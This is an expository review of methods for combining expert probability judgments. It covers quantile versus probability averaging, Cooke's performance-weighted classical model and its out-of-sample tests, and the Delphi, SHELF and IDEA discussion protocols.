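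Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, argue for averaging experts' quantiles rather than their probabilities. Both methods give a distribution with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. They also found that it did better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

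There is good reason to worry that averaged distributions are too spread out. *Combining probability forecasts* proves that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. Suppose half of a laboratory's protocols work, and two well-calibrated reviewers each give a protocol an 80% chance on the basis of entirely separate evidence. Each reviewer's evidence multiplies the odds of success by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. An analyst can correct for this by adjusting the pooled probabilities, but working out the size of the adjustment again requires questions with known answers, in the form of a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

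Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, replies that averaging quantiles ignores the experts' disagreement. The variance of an equally weighted pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. If the two experts above have bell-shaped distributions, the first term is about 0.09 and the second is 25. Averaging their quantiles gives a variance of about 0.09, which would stay the same even if their means were a thousand units apart.

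Cooke compared the methods on the seed questions of the same 49 panels. The averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 panels and below 0.001 in 15. The equally weighted pools of distributions scored below 0.05 in 2 panels and below 0.001 in 1. The averaged quantiles were about twice as informative on average, but much of that precision was false.

Cooke's results don't necessarily contradict those from the economists, whose growth forecasts probably overlap more than the answers of a typical expert panel. When experts mostly agree and each is somewhat too cautious, a narrower combination can be an improvement, but it's hard to know in advance when it will be. In two panels that Cooke examines closely, some experts' ranges did not overlap. The averaged quantiles scored 0.45 in one and about 0.0000000002 in the other, mainly because of where the true values happened to fall.

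Cooke does recommend averaging quantiles for a different task, interpolating between one expert's distributions. Suppose an expert has given distributions for how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, and the analyst needs one for 15 kilometres. Pooling the two distributions could give more uncertainty at 15 kilometres than the expert had at 20, which makes no sense. Averaging the quantiles avoids this problem, and there is no disagreement to preserve because both distributions come from the same person.

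### Ground beef and fat tails

The Salmonella question about ground beef shows how averaging experts' best guesses can mislead. The medians of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools were fairly close to the true number, 200, but the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, according to Cooke and colleagues (Cooke's magazine article printed 553). A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot, but they have much less effect on the median of a pool, which is the value with half of the pooled probability below it.

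Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, published in Decision Analysis, that this is a general problem. The errors in experts' point forecasts appear to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values occur too often for averages to settle. *Wisdom or Madness*, a 2025 conference paper by Cooke, illustrates this with numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Their running average soon settles near 0.5. The running average of their inverses (10 for 0.1, 1,000 for 0.001) never settles. About one inverse in a thousand exceeds 1,000 and one in a million exceeds a million, so sooner or later a new extreme value moves the average again.

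The conference paper covers 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts. Cooke measured each error as a proportion of the true value and found that the running average of these errors kept jumping up. Averaging the medians within each panel was only slightly better than picking an expert at random. Larger panels tended to have slightly larger errors, and the 2026 paper concludes that adding experts makes averaged point forecasts worse.

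That last conclusion is less secure than the others. The relation between panel size and error was weak. Cooke also points out that the average error was about 23,000 times the true value in these 40 panels, but about 1,500 times in an earlier set that included smaller panels. By his own argument, though, averages of fat-tailed errors are unstable, and a single huge miss on a tiny true value can dominate the average over hundreds of questions. An analyst could also take the median of the experts' best guesses, as Galton preferred for the ox. The median of the inverted numbers above does settle, at about 2, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

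The 2026 paper is no reason to reject equal weights when experts give whole distributions, because Cooke finds that larger and more diverse panels then improve statistical accuracy. His earlier figures with Marti and Mazzuchi suggest that most of the gain in accuracy over averaging medians comes from pooling distributions, even with equal weights. Across 570 seed questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times the error from the median of a performance-weighted one. Performance weighting therefore reduced the typical error by only about another 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

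## Have the experts discuss and revise: Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Two reviewers who agree about a protocol can still give different probabilities if they interpret the question differently. For example, one might give a 30% chance of success with a single attempt in mind, while the other gives 66% with three independent attempts in mind. These answers are consistent, because a 30% chance per attempt gives a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of at least one success. Their average, 48%, would be wrong for either question even if both reviewers were right. Seed questions would not fix this misunderstanding, but the reviewers could clear it up in a two-minute conversation.

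People who favour discussion think much disagreement between experts arises like this, from misread questions or evidence that only some of them have seen. The statisticians Jeremy Oakley, Anthony O'Hagan and John Paul Gosling want the experts to talk until they can settle on one distribution. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and Marissa McBride, whose method grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government, want the experts to talk without having to agree. Discussion also lets experts combine their evidence. The two reviewers in the earlier example, who each said 80% on separate evidence, could compare notes and move towards 94%, whereas averaging their forecasts would give 80%.

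*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a group that estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, a survey would count per two-minute tow at one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. Every member but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining guess was so large that the mean was 10.16. After discussion, three members revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The survey found 0.14. Using the median would also have reduced the effect of the huge guess, since it was no higher than 0.50 even before the discussion. But the analyst couldn't learn from the median whether the person who gave that guess had misread the question or knew of an outbreak.

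### Delphi: anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire alone, and a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The experts don't interact directly or know who gave which answer. *Building a tool to assess malaria surveillance and response capacity* describes a typical case, in which each expert received her own earlier ratings, the average and spread of the group's ratings, and the other experts' anonymous written comments.

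Anonymity lets an expert change her mind without embarrassment and keeps her from deferring to a comment because her department head wrote it. But an expert who sees only the average and her own distance from it has little basis for revising her answer except the urge to move closer. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, conclude from earlier reviews that Delphi can improve accuracy over successive rounds, but that answers often converge without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers. Passing written comments through a facilitator is also a slow way to discover that two experts have read a question differently.

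### SHELF: one distribution for the whole panel

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together in a meeting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) summarizes the steps. The facilitator trains the experts on a practice problem, and they declare their interests, expertise and the evidence they are relying on. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles (the values that the truth has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below). The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's numbers and shows the group all the curves. The experts explain their differences and try to agree on one distribution. The facilitator tells them what it implies, for example that a protein yield has a 15% chance of reaching 10 milligrams per litre, and they adjust it until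 they accept the implications.

Experts often can't agree, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. An expert who has spent her career on a technique can privately think an experiment has a 90% chance of working and still accept that such an observer would say 60%.

This makes the panel do the weighting, since a rational observer would lean towards the better-supported view. Hanea and colleagues object that these weights are implicit. Nobody can recalculate them, and another facilitator might have got a different curve from the same experts. SHELF's supporters can answer that the experts have at least endorsed the result. When Williams and colleagues averaged three neurologists' distributions for how often a new test would detect a disease, the average had peaks near 0.8 and 1 and little probability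 near 0.9, which no sensible person would believe. But it did show that the neurologists disagreed, which a single smooth curve hides.

### IDEA: talk together, answer alone

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert investigates the question and gives a private estimate. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates under code names, and the experts discuss them by email, by video or in person. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, without asking the group to agree.

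For a measured quantity, the facilitator asks four questions. What is the lowest plausible value, what is the highest, what is your best estimate, and how confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the truth? The extremes come first so that experts consider how the answer could be surprisingly low or high before they settle on a figure. The analyst then converts every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects a protein yield between 5 and 17 milligrams per litre, with a best estimate of 8, and is 60% confident. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side by 80/60:

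lower end = 8 − (8 − 5) × 80/60 = 4

upper end = 8 + (17 − 8) × 80/60 = 20

Experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they fill in fixed quantiles, according to a 2010 study that IDEA's developers rely on. The conversion is crude because it widens a 60% range by only 33% to get an 80% range, which should be 52% wider if the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve. The experts see the converted ranges before the discussion and can correct them afterwards.

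For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a protocol working, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. Hanea and colleagues concede that the lowest and highest have no clear meaning for a one-off event. The main purpose of asking for them is to make the expert think harder about the best probability.

Better wording can prevent some of the misunderstandings that discussion would otherwise have to clear up. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for trials in rare diseases, suggests asking doctors how many of 20 patients like theirs would have a given outcome, since this is closer to their experience than an odds ratio. It also advises having two independent specialists check the questions. But in the reef exercise, two questions still proved ambiguous after the agencies that collected the data had reviewed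 them all.

### Are the revised answers closer to the truth?

That exercise is also the best-documented test of IDEA. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 participants to predict 14 future measurements on the reef, including water temperature, coral bleaching and starfish density. The participants were randomly assigned to eight groups. They had two weeks to make private estimates, then discussed them by email within their groups for ten days. Fifty-eight people finished. The researchers could score only 13 of the 14 questions because the method for counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

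The table gives median accuracy scores on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible error on a single question.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| One participant's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| A group's error | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| True values inside a group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Averaging participants' estimates reduced error more than discussion did. Before discussion, the median group's error was about a quarter lower than the median participant's, and discussion reduced it by about another eighth. The improvement in the groups' ranges was equivalent to one more question out of 13. Of the 44 participants who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. But when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time. Pooling all 58 participants' estimates was no better than using a typical group of five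 to nine.

The study had no control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion, so people may have improved just by reconsidering their answers. The 18 participants who dropped out are a partial substitute. Their first answers were as good as everyone else's, but those who revised ended up ahead of them. This suggests that revising helped, but it doesn't show that discussion was the reason.

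Hanea and colleagues found the same pattern, with the same weakness, in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency. Over four years, 150 participants used IDEA to estimate the probabilities of events such as Turkey releasing the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Most of those who changed their estimates moved towards what actually happened. Participants who posted more comments and links also had better Brier scores, though keen participants may just be better forecasters. Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, however active they had been. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges made them more confident, which is a poor reason for confidence.

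### SHELF against the classical model

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model on the same experts and questions, and knew of no earlier direct comparison. To help plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, they asked three consultants who had worked on the test ten seed questions about how often the disease occurs and how doctors diagnose it. The consultants answered alone, then met, discussed the anonymized answers and agreed on one distribution for each question. The researchers compared these distributions with pools of the private answers. For the classical model, they set the weights for each question from the other nine, so the test was out of sample.

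| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weighting | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last. The classical model gave the most accurate medians. SHELF did best on the other two scores, which are better when a distribution puts a lot of probability close to the true value.

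Three experts and ten questions are too few to show which method is better, and the comparison has other problems. The squared errors combine questions about percentages with questions about cases per 100,000 people, so a few questions may dominate the total. The paper's formula for the calibration score also uses a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of seeds. Cooke uses one fewer than the number of bins, which would be three here. If the researchers calculated the weights with nine degrees of freedom, they made poor calibration look much less serious than it was. For example, expert B's record from the earlier example would score 0.09 instead of 0.002.

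Even if the calculations are right, the study compared answers that had been through a discussion with answers that had not. SHELF's advantage could come entirely from the meeting, where a facilitator was there to explain the questions, rather than from agreeing on a single curve. A fairer test would have had the experts answer privately again after the meeting, then compared pools of those answers with the agreed distributions.

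One consultant's answers support discussion more strongly than the scores do. The classical model gave this consultant, one of three, no weight. The consultant's answers to the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people were far from the others', perhaps because of the change of scale, and moved closer after the three talked. Without those four questions, the consultant would have had the largest weight, 45%. If the unfamiliar scale was the reason, the seed questions had mostly measured the consultant's misunderstanding of it.

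### What can go wrong

Discussion has its own ways of making judgments worse, and the three methods guard against them differently.

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior or forceful experts dominate | Experts stay anonymous and have no direct contact | Private judgments come first, and a facilitator leads the discussion | Final estimates are private and anonymous |
| Experts anchor on a number | Experts answer alone before seeing the group's figures | The facilitator asks for the extremes before the median | The extremes come first, and background data usually wait until after the first estimates |
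| The group agrees without becoming more accurate | Experts can send reasons along with numbers | The experts imagine an impartial observer and check what the curve implies | Nobody seeks agreement, and the report includes each expert's final answer |

SHELF is the most vulnerable to a dominant expert, because the experts produce the final answer together. Burgman, Carr and colleagues (2011), in *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment*, warn that experts' biases can combine with their social status to produce judgments that are "both unassailable and wrong". The most confident expert doesn't deserve extra influence either. Narrower ranges express more confidence, but Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the width of people's ranges and their accuracy among tournament participants who had answered at least 20 questions.

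Private first estimates stop experts from copying each other, but experts can then become attached to their own numbers. In the reef study, the median participant who stayed to the end changed only three of 13 best estimates. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink there, but people who rarely change their estimates are unlikely to show much groupthink or learn much from each other.

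The danger in agreement is the hardest to detect, because shared knowledge and shared overconfidence both make a group's distribution narrower. The neurologists' agreed distributions were usually narrower than the pools, and Williams and colleagues could not tell which was the cause. Answers to more questions with known outcomes would help distinguish the two.

### Discussion and seed questions together

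IDEA's developers leave the final calculation open, so an analyst can have the experts discuss the question and then apply the classical model's weights to their private answers. Bolger and Rowe, who doubt that unequal weights help, recommend that experts reach agreement instead. Hanea and colleagues accept their case for discussion but reject agreement as the goal, and regard past performance as a good basis for weights. In the tournament, the correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. This may ease any worry among Cooke's supporters that discussion makes experts' errors more alike, so that pooling cancels fewer of them.

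Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried this combination on the reef data in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They converted each participant's final range to a 90% range, then treated its ends as the 5% and 95% quantiles and the best estimate as the median. They applied the classical model within each of the eight groups. Only 23 of the 58 participants had a calibration score above 0.05, even after feedback and discussion.

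| Median over eight groups | Calibration score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles, IDEA's usual method | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights with optimized cut-off | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| The same, with item-specific weights | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of the gain came from replacing averaged quantiles with an equal-weight linear pool. Performance weighting made the pools more informative without improving their calibration, and in some groups it made the best estimates less accurate than the median participant's. The study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to evaluate them, which biases the comparison in favor of performance weighting. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weighting can improve IDEA's results but can't be relied on in advance to do so.

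An analyst who combines the methods also has to decide which answers to score. Scoring the seed answers experts gave before discussion can give someone a low score for misreading a scale, as may have happened to the neurologist. If the analyst instead scores answers revised after discussion, a weak expert can get a good score by copying a strong one, and then get too much weight on a target question where there is nobody to copy. One solution is to let the panel discuss what the seed questions mean but not their answers. The experts would then answer the seed questions privately and discuss only the target questions in full.

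## Do scores on test questions pick out better experts?

Supporters of the classical model and of equal weighting can test their claims on the same data. Analysts have kept the records from 94 panels, including each expert's quantiles on the seed questions and the true values. Anyone can use these to recalculate the pooled estimates under each method and see which describes the true values better.

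Cooke and Goossens compiled the first database, which covers 45 panels up to 2006. Its 521 experts gave more than 67,000 distributions on subjects such as leaking pipe flanges, space debris and volcanoes. Each panel had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. The second database covers later panels, and by 2020 it included 49 of them, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues consider the later studies better funded, better documented and more alike in design than the earlier ones.

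Neither database is a random sample of expert panels. Clients commissioned these studies, and analysts could find seed questions for them, so the results may not apply to subjects where nobody can write good seed questions. Many of the analysts had also developed or promoted the classical model. But Cooke made the data public, and sceptics have used it to run their own comparisons.

### Three quarters of the experts fail

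Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of the 530 experts, or around 400, had a calibration score below 0.05. If all 530 had been well calibrated, about 27 would have scored that low by chance.

An expert needs a fairly poor record to fail this test, so many moderately overconfident experts pass. With ten seeds, a well-calibrated expert should have only about one true value outside her 90% ranges. An expert with four outside, two on each side, still scores 0.10 and passes. Experts who fail usually have at least five true values outside their ranges or a heavily one-sided record, such as nine of the ten true values below their medians. But a single surprise that affects several seed questions can make well-calibrated experts fail together.

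An expert who knows the subject well can still fail. Hemming and colleagues imagine someone whose median is exactly right on nine of ten questions. Exact hits count towards the bin below the median, so her counts in the four bins could be 1, 9, 0 and 0, and she would fail. That record is very unlikely, but experts with good medians and narrow ranges, like the engineers at the Boston embankment, are common. Such an expert's best guesses may be useful, but nobody should put her stated 5% chance of a disaster straight into a risk calculation.

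A panel of such experts can also produce a well-calibrated pool. Only two of the equal-weight pools from these 49 panels scored below 0.05 on calibration, because averaging distributions that disagree produces a wide distribution. Both sides can therefore accept that most experts are overconfident. They disagree about whether an analyst can identify the better-calibrated minority and improve the pool by giving them more weight.

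### Testing a pool on its own training questions

The simplest comparison uses the seed questions twice, first to set the weights and then to score the pools. In the first database, the performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score than the equal-weight pool in 44 of 45 panels. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) repeated the comparison on the 33 panels completed between 2006 and March 2015. The performance-weighted pool had the higher combined score in 32 of them, and its score was typically 3.4 times that of the equal-weight pool.

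This is weak evidence, because the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the performance-weighted pool its best score on these same questions. With ten experts, the analyst can try up to ten versions of that pool but only one equal-weight pool. When the performance-weighted pool did not use an optimized cut-off, the equal-weight pool was better calibrated in about 30% of the 33 panels.

The combined score that sets the experts' weights in the classical model is also the measure used to evaluate the result, so the model has an advantage over methods that ignore that score. Someone who mainly wants an accurate best guess, or 90% ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time, might rank the pools differently.

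### Holding some questions back

An out-of-sample test deals with the first problem by scoring the pools on questions not used to set the weights. Clemen ran the first one in 2008. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used the new pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 panels he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least that well about 21% of the time.

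Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then used the same test on larger sets of panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting among 28 panels but not among 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those produced by Excalibur, the standard software.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads, so the experts do equally badly and get equal weight. Their pooled forecast gives heads a 50% chance.

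Now suppose the analyst leaves out one of the tails. The remaining five heads and four tails are four times as likely under the first expert's probability as under the second's, so the first expert gets 80% of the weight. The pool then gives tails a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, although the missing toss was a tail. Leaving out a head causes the same mistake in the other direction. Over all ten tosses, the results are nearly 90 times less likely under the pool's predictions than under a constant forecast of 50%.

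This example depends on an exactly even split. If eight of the ten tosses had been heads, the same procedure would have favoured performance weighting by a factor of about seven. Leaving out one question can therefore badly mislead an analyst about a single panel, but the example doesn't show how large the bias is across many panels.

Later researchers held back several questions at once. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every way of dividing each panel's seeds into a training set, used to calculate the weights, and a test set. A panel with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. Colson and Cooke prefer to use only the splits that put 80% of the seeds in the training set, which leaves 45 splits for a ten-seed panel. The analyst scores both pools on the two test questions in each split and averages the results. Cooke and colleagues later extended this test to all 49 panels.

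| Comparison | Panels | Performance weighting ahead | Probability of this many wins if the methods were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed left out | 14 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 62 | 45 | 0.0002 |
| Colson and Cooke, all splits | 33 | 23 | 0.018 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% for training | 33 | 26 | 0.001 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% for training | 49 | 42 | 0.0000002 |

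The rows overlap, since the 49 panels include the earlier 33. Eggstaff's 62 panels also include some large studies that he divided into parts. Colson and Cooke later removed these and any duplicates, which left 40 of his panels. Performance weighting did better in 31 of them.

Colson and Cooke chose 80% because smaller training sets gave unstable weights and were less like the full study. Performance weighting also won most often at 80% and one other training size. The choice therefore probably makes the method look a little better than it is, but performance weighting won in at least 19 of the 33 panels at every size they tried. If none of those 33 results later changed, it also won in all 16 panels that Cooke and colleagues added after the 80% rule was set.

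Performance weighting's advantage is much smaller on new questions. Across the 33 panels, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted pool's combined score to the equal-weight pool's fell from 3.4 on the training questions to 1.4 on new ones. A panel's ratio on the training questions is also a poor guide to its ratio on new ones. The San Diego panel's ratio was 1.7 on the training questions but less than 0.5 on new ones. Nebraska was the only panel in which performance weighting did worse than equal weighting on the training questions, but its ratio on new ones was 1.7.

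Performance weighting helped most when a panel's best expert was well calibrated. Across the 49 panels, the typical out-of-sample ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seed questions mattered less. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst could run the out-of-sample test on each new panel and use equal weights if performance weighting fails it.

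### What the narrower ranges cost

Performance weighting scored higher overall in these tests because it gave narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted pools had a mean calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal-weight pools. In the 33 earlier panels, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative when at least half the seed questions were in the training set. These figures roughly explain the overall result, since 0.43 / 0.54 × 2 is about 1.6 and the typical ratio of combined scores in the 49 panels was 1.63.

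Cooke and colleagues call the loss of calibration modest, but a test on two questions can't show much. A pool still scores 0.19 if one of the two true values falls outside its 90% range, and it scores below 0.05 only if both do.

A perfectly calibrated pool would average 0.56 on two questions, so the equal-weight pools were close to ideal. If the whole shortfall comes from ranges that are too narrow, a mean score of 0.54 implies that the 90% ranges contain the truth nearly 90% of the time, and a mean of 0.43 implies that they contain it only about 75% of the time. This conversion is rough, partly because panels with more seeds had larger test sets, but a gap of that size would matter to anyone who relies on the ranges.

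Small test sets also weaken the rule that calibration should dominate the combined score. Suppose a pool's 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On two questions, its calibration score would average about 0.33, compared with 0.56 for a perfectly calibrated pool. If the first pool were twice as informative, it would have the higher combined score on average, because 0.33 × 2 is more than 0.56. On ten questions, the first pool would typically miss four and have a calibration score of at most 0.10, and doubling its information score would not make up for that.

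Colson and Cooke argue that small test sets affect both pools equally, so the ratio of their scores stays fair. This holds if the pools are equally well calibrated. If one is overconfident, a short test hides much of its overconfidence but still gives it full credit for narrow ranges. A useful check would be to compare performance weighting with giving all the weight to one randomly chosen expert. That would often also produce a narrower distribution than equal weighting, so performance weighting should have to beat it by a clear margin.

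### Are the best guesses closer to the truth?

The classical model gives no credit for a median close to the true value, so the accuracy of the pools' medians is a more independent test. Eggstaff and colleagues found that the performance-weighted pool's median was closer than the equal-weight pool's in 74% of about 75 million out-of-sample predictions. These predictions reuse the answers of 62 panels in many different splits, so they provide much less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

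Cooke and colleagues calculated error ratios for the later database to measure how much closer the medians were. For each question, they divided the error from averaging the experts' medians by the error of a pool's median. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios, so that a question about tonnes counted as much as one about percentages.

| Method | Benchmark error divided by this method's error | Reduction in error |
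|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians (benchmark) | 1 | 0 |
| Median of the equal-weight pool | 1.46 | 32% |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 1.65 | 39% |

The paper calls these reductions of 46% and 65%, which overstates them, because an error that falls from 1.65 to 1 has fallen by 39%. Performance weighting accounts for only 7 of those 39 percentage points. The rest comes from pooling whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Cooke and colleagues left out ten questions on which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, because the ratio would have been infinite, and this slightly understates the method's advantage. But they also set the weights using the same questions they used for the comparison, which overstates it.

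Neither pool was especially accurate. The performance-weighted median came within 10% of the true value on 94 of 569 questions, and the equal-weight median did so on 81.

### Could chance explain the differences between experts?

In the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. But equally skilled experts can also get very different scores if they are all overconfident, so a large gap doesn't by itself show that some experts are far better than others. Suppose everyone on a ten-person panel gives 90% ranges that contain the truth 60% of the time. On ten seed questions, one expert might miss only two true values and score 0.83, while another misses seven and scores 0.0001.

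Cooke and colleagues use the term "random expert hypothesis" for the idea that experts' scores differ only by chance. They checked it with the shuffling test described earlier, which compares each real panel with 1,000 panels of imaginary experts, created by randomly redistributing the real panel's answers.

If some members of a panel are consistently good and others consistently bad, the real panel should have a higher average calibration score than the shuffled ones, because shuffling spreads the bad answers among all the imaginary experts. Suppose two experts answer ten seeds each. The first has counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four bins and scores 0.83, while the second has 4, 1, 1 and 4 and scores almost zero, so their average is about 0.42. Shuffling might give the imaginary experts counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 and of 3, 2, 2 and 3. The total in each bin is the same, but the scores are 0.10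 and 0.002, and their average is only 0.05.

The real panel's average beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 panels, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion attempts. Cooke and colleagues repeated the test with the highest score, the lowest score and the spread of scores in each panel, for both the calibration score and the combined score, and rejected the hypothesis every time. Shuffling reproduced the very low scores less well than the very high ones, so the data give stronger evidence that some experts are consistently bad than that some are consistently excellent.

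Cooke and colleagues suggest that experts may differ only by chance in about a fifth of the panels. They get this figure by adding up the 49 p-values for average calibration, which come to 10.6. This wrongly treats each p-value as the probability that the panel's experts differ only by chance. In a panel where they do, the p-value averages 0.5, so about 21 such panels could produce the same total if the other panels' p-values were close to zero. The share could therefore be as high as two fifths. The test also found larger differences in panels with more seed questions, which suggests that it misses some real differences in panels with fewer.

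Rejecting the hypothesis does not refute the claim that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. In the earlier example of two experts predicting cell survival, one expert was better, yet weights estimated from ten seed questions did worse than equal weights. The shuffling test is good evidence that experts differ in how well they answer the seed questions, but whether those differences can produce useful weights depends on how large they are and how accurately a few questions can measure them.

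### Weights that swing between zero and 100%

That measurement can be very inaccurate. In the 2018 ice-sheet panel, seven experts' weights swung between zero and 100% depending on which seed questions Cooke and colleagues left out. An out-of-sample test therefore scores hundreds of slightly varied pools, most of which differ from the one the study would use. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support performance weighting as a method but don't validate any particular set of weights. The 42 wins in 49 panels show that performance weighting tends to raise the combined score, but they don't show a client whether the expert who has the most weight in her own panel deserves it.

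Swings in the weights matter less if the leading experts give similar answers, but sometimes their answers differ. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts who predicted office rents in Dutch cities. The researchers left out each of the 16 seed questions in turn and recalculated the pool. Its scores hardly changed, but in eight of the 16 cases its distributions changed about as much as the experts differed from one another. Leaving out certain questions pushed the second manager's calibration score below the third's, so the pool could combine the third manager with the best one.

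Small details also had large effects in the reef study. The highest calibration score among its 58 participants was 0.53, although 0.93 was possible. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) attributes the whole difference to one more true value outside the expert's ranges. On two questions the true count was zero. The software couldn't handle ranges that started at zero, so the researchers had set the lowest possible estimate at 0.00001, and the true value counted as a miss for everyone. When they changed the two true values to 0.000011, the median calibration score for nearly every kind of pool rose from about 0.36 to more than 0.53.

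Hemming and colleagues also found that some participants did better than their group's average, but that years of experience, colleagues' recommendations and self-ratings didn't identify them. Even a noisy test may therefore be a better guide to who will judge well than the credentials panels normally rely on.

### Scoring the target questions

All these comparisons use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. The same analyst usually chose both sets, and the experts answered them in the same sitting. Cooke and Goossens concede that nobody has settled whether differences in calibration persist beyond the seed questions. They expect this will probably remain unsettled, because panels meet to answer questions whose answers can't be obtained.

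The Dutch rents are an exception. The 16 seed questions were about published rent indices, and the 15 target questions were about rents for properties that the investment firm managed. The researchers collected the actual rents a year later. On the seeds alone, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equal-weight pool 0.06. With the targets added, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005. This favours performance weighting, but the database lists all 31 questions as seeds, so the researchers may have used the targets to recalculate the weights. Rents in the same market also tend to move together. The equal-weight pool was badly calibrated, but its medians on the seed questions were slightly closer to the true values than the performance-weighted pool's.

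A cleaner test would fix the weights before anyone knew the answers to the target questions, keep every expert's distributions, including those of experts with no weight, and score both pools once the answers arrived. The researchers would need to agree beforehand on the measures, including the combined score, the accuracy of the medians and the share of true values inside the 90% ranges. If performance weighting does better in 86% of panels, as it did in the out-of-sample tests, a study of 15 panels would have about an 85% chance of showing a significant advantage. If it does better in only 60%, researchers would need about 150 panels. Answers to questions about the future of the ice sheets may take decades to arrive, but a panel that predicts the results of short laboratory experiments could have its answers within weeks.

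## Can test questions stand in for the question that matters?

Most target questions never get an answer, so an analyst usually has to judge in advance whether scores on the seeds will carry over. Cooke and Goossens suggest that the client imagine two experts, one who gave precise and reliable answers to the seed questions and one who gave confident answers that were far off. If the client would still give both the same influence on the target question, the seeds are not relevant enough to set weights. In their view, an analyst who can't find relevant seeds should settle for something more modest, such as a survey of expert opinion.

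### What makes a good seed question

Cooke and Goossens cite evidence that scores on general-knowledge (almanac) questions don't predict how well experts judge quantities in their own field. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close their subject is to that of the target question and by whether the answer is already available.

| | Answer not yet available (prediction) | Answer already available (retrodiction) |
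|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target | Best | Reasonable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable | Last resort |

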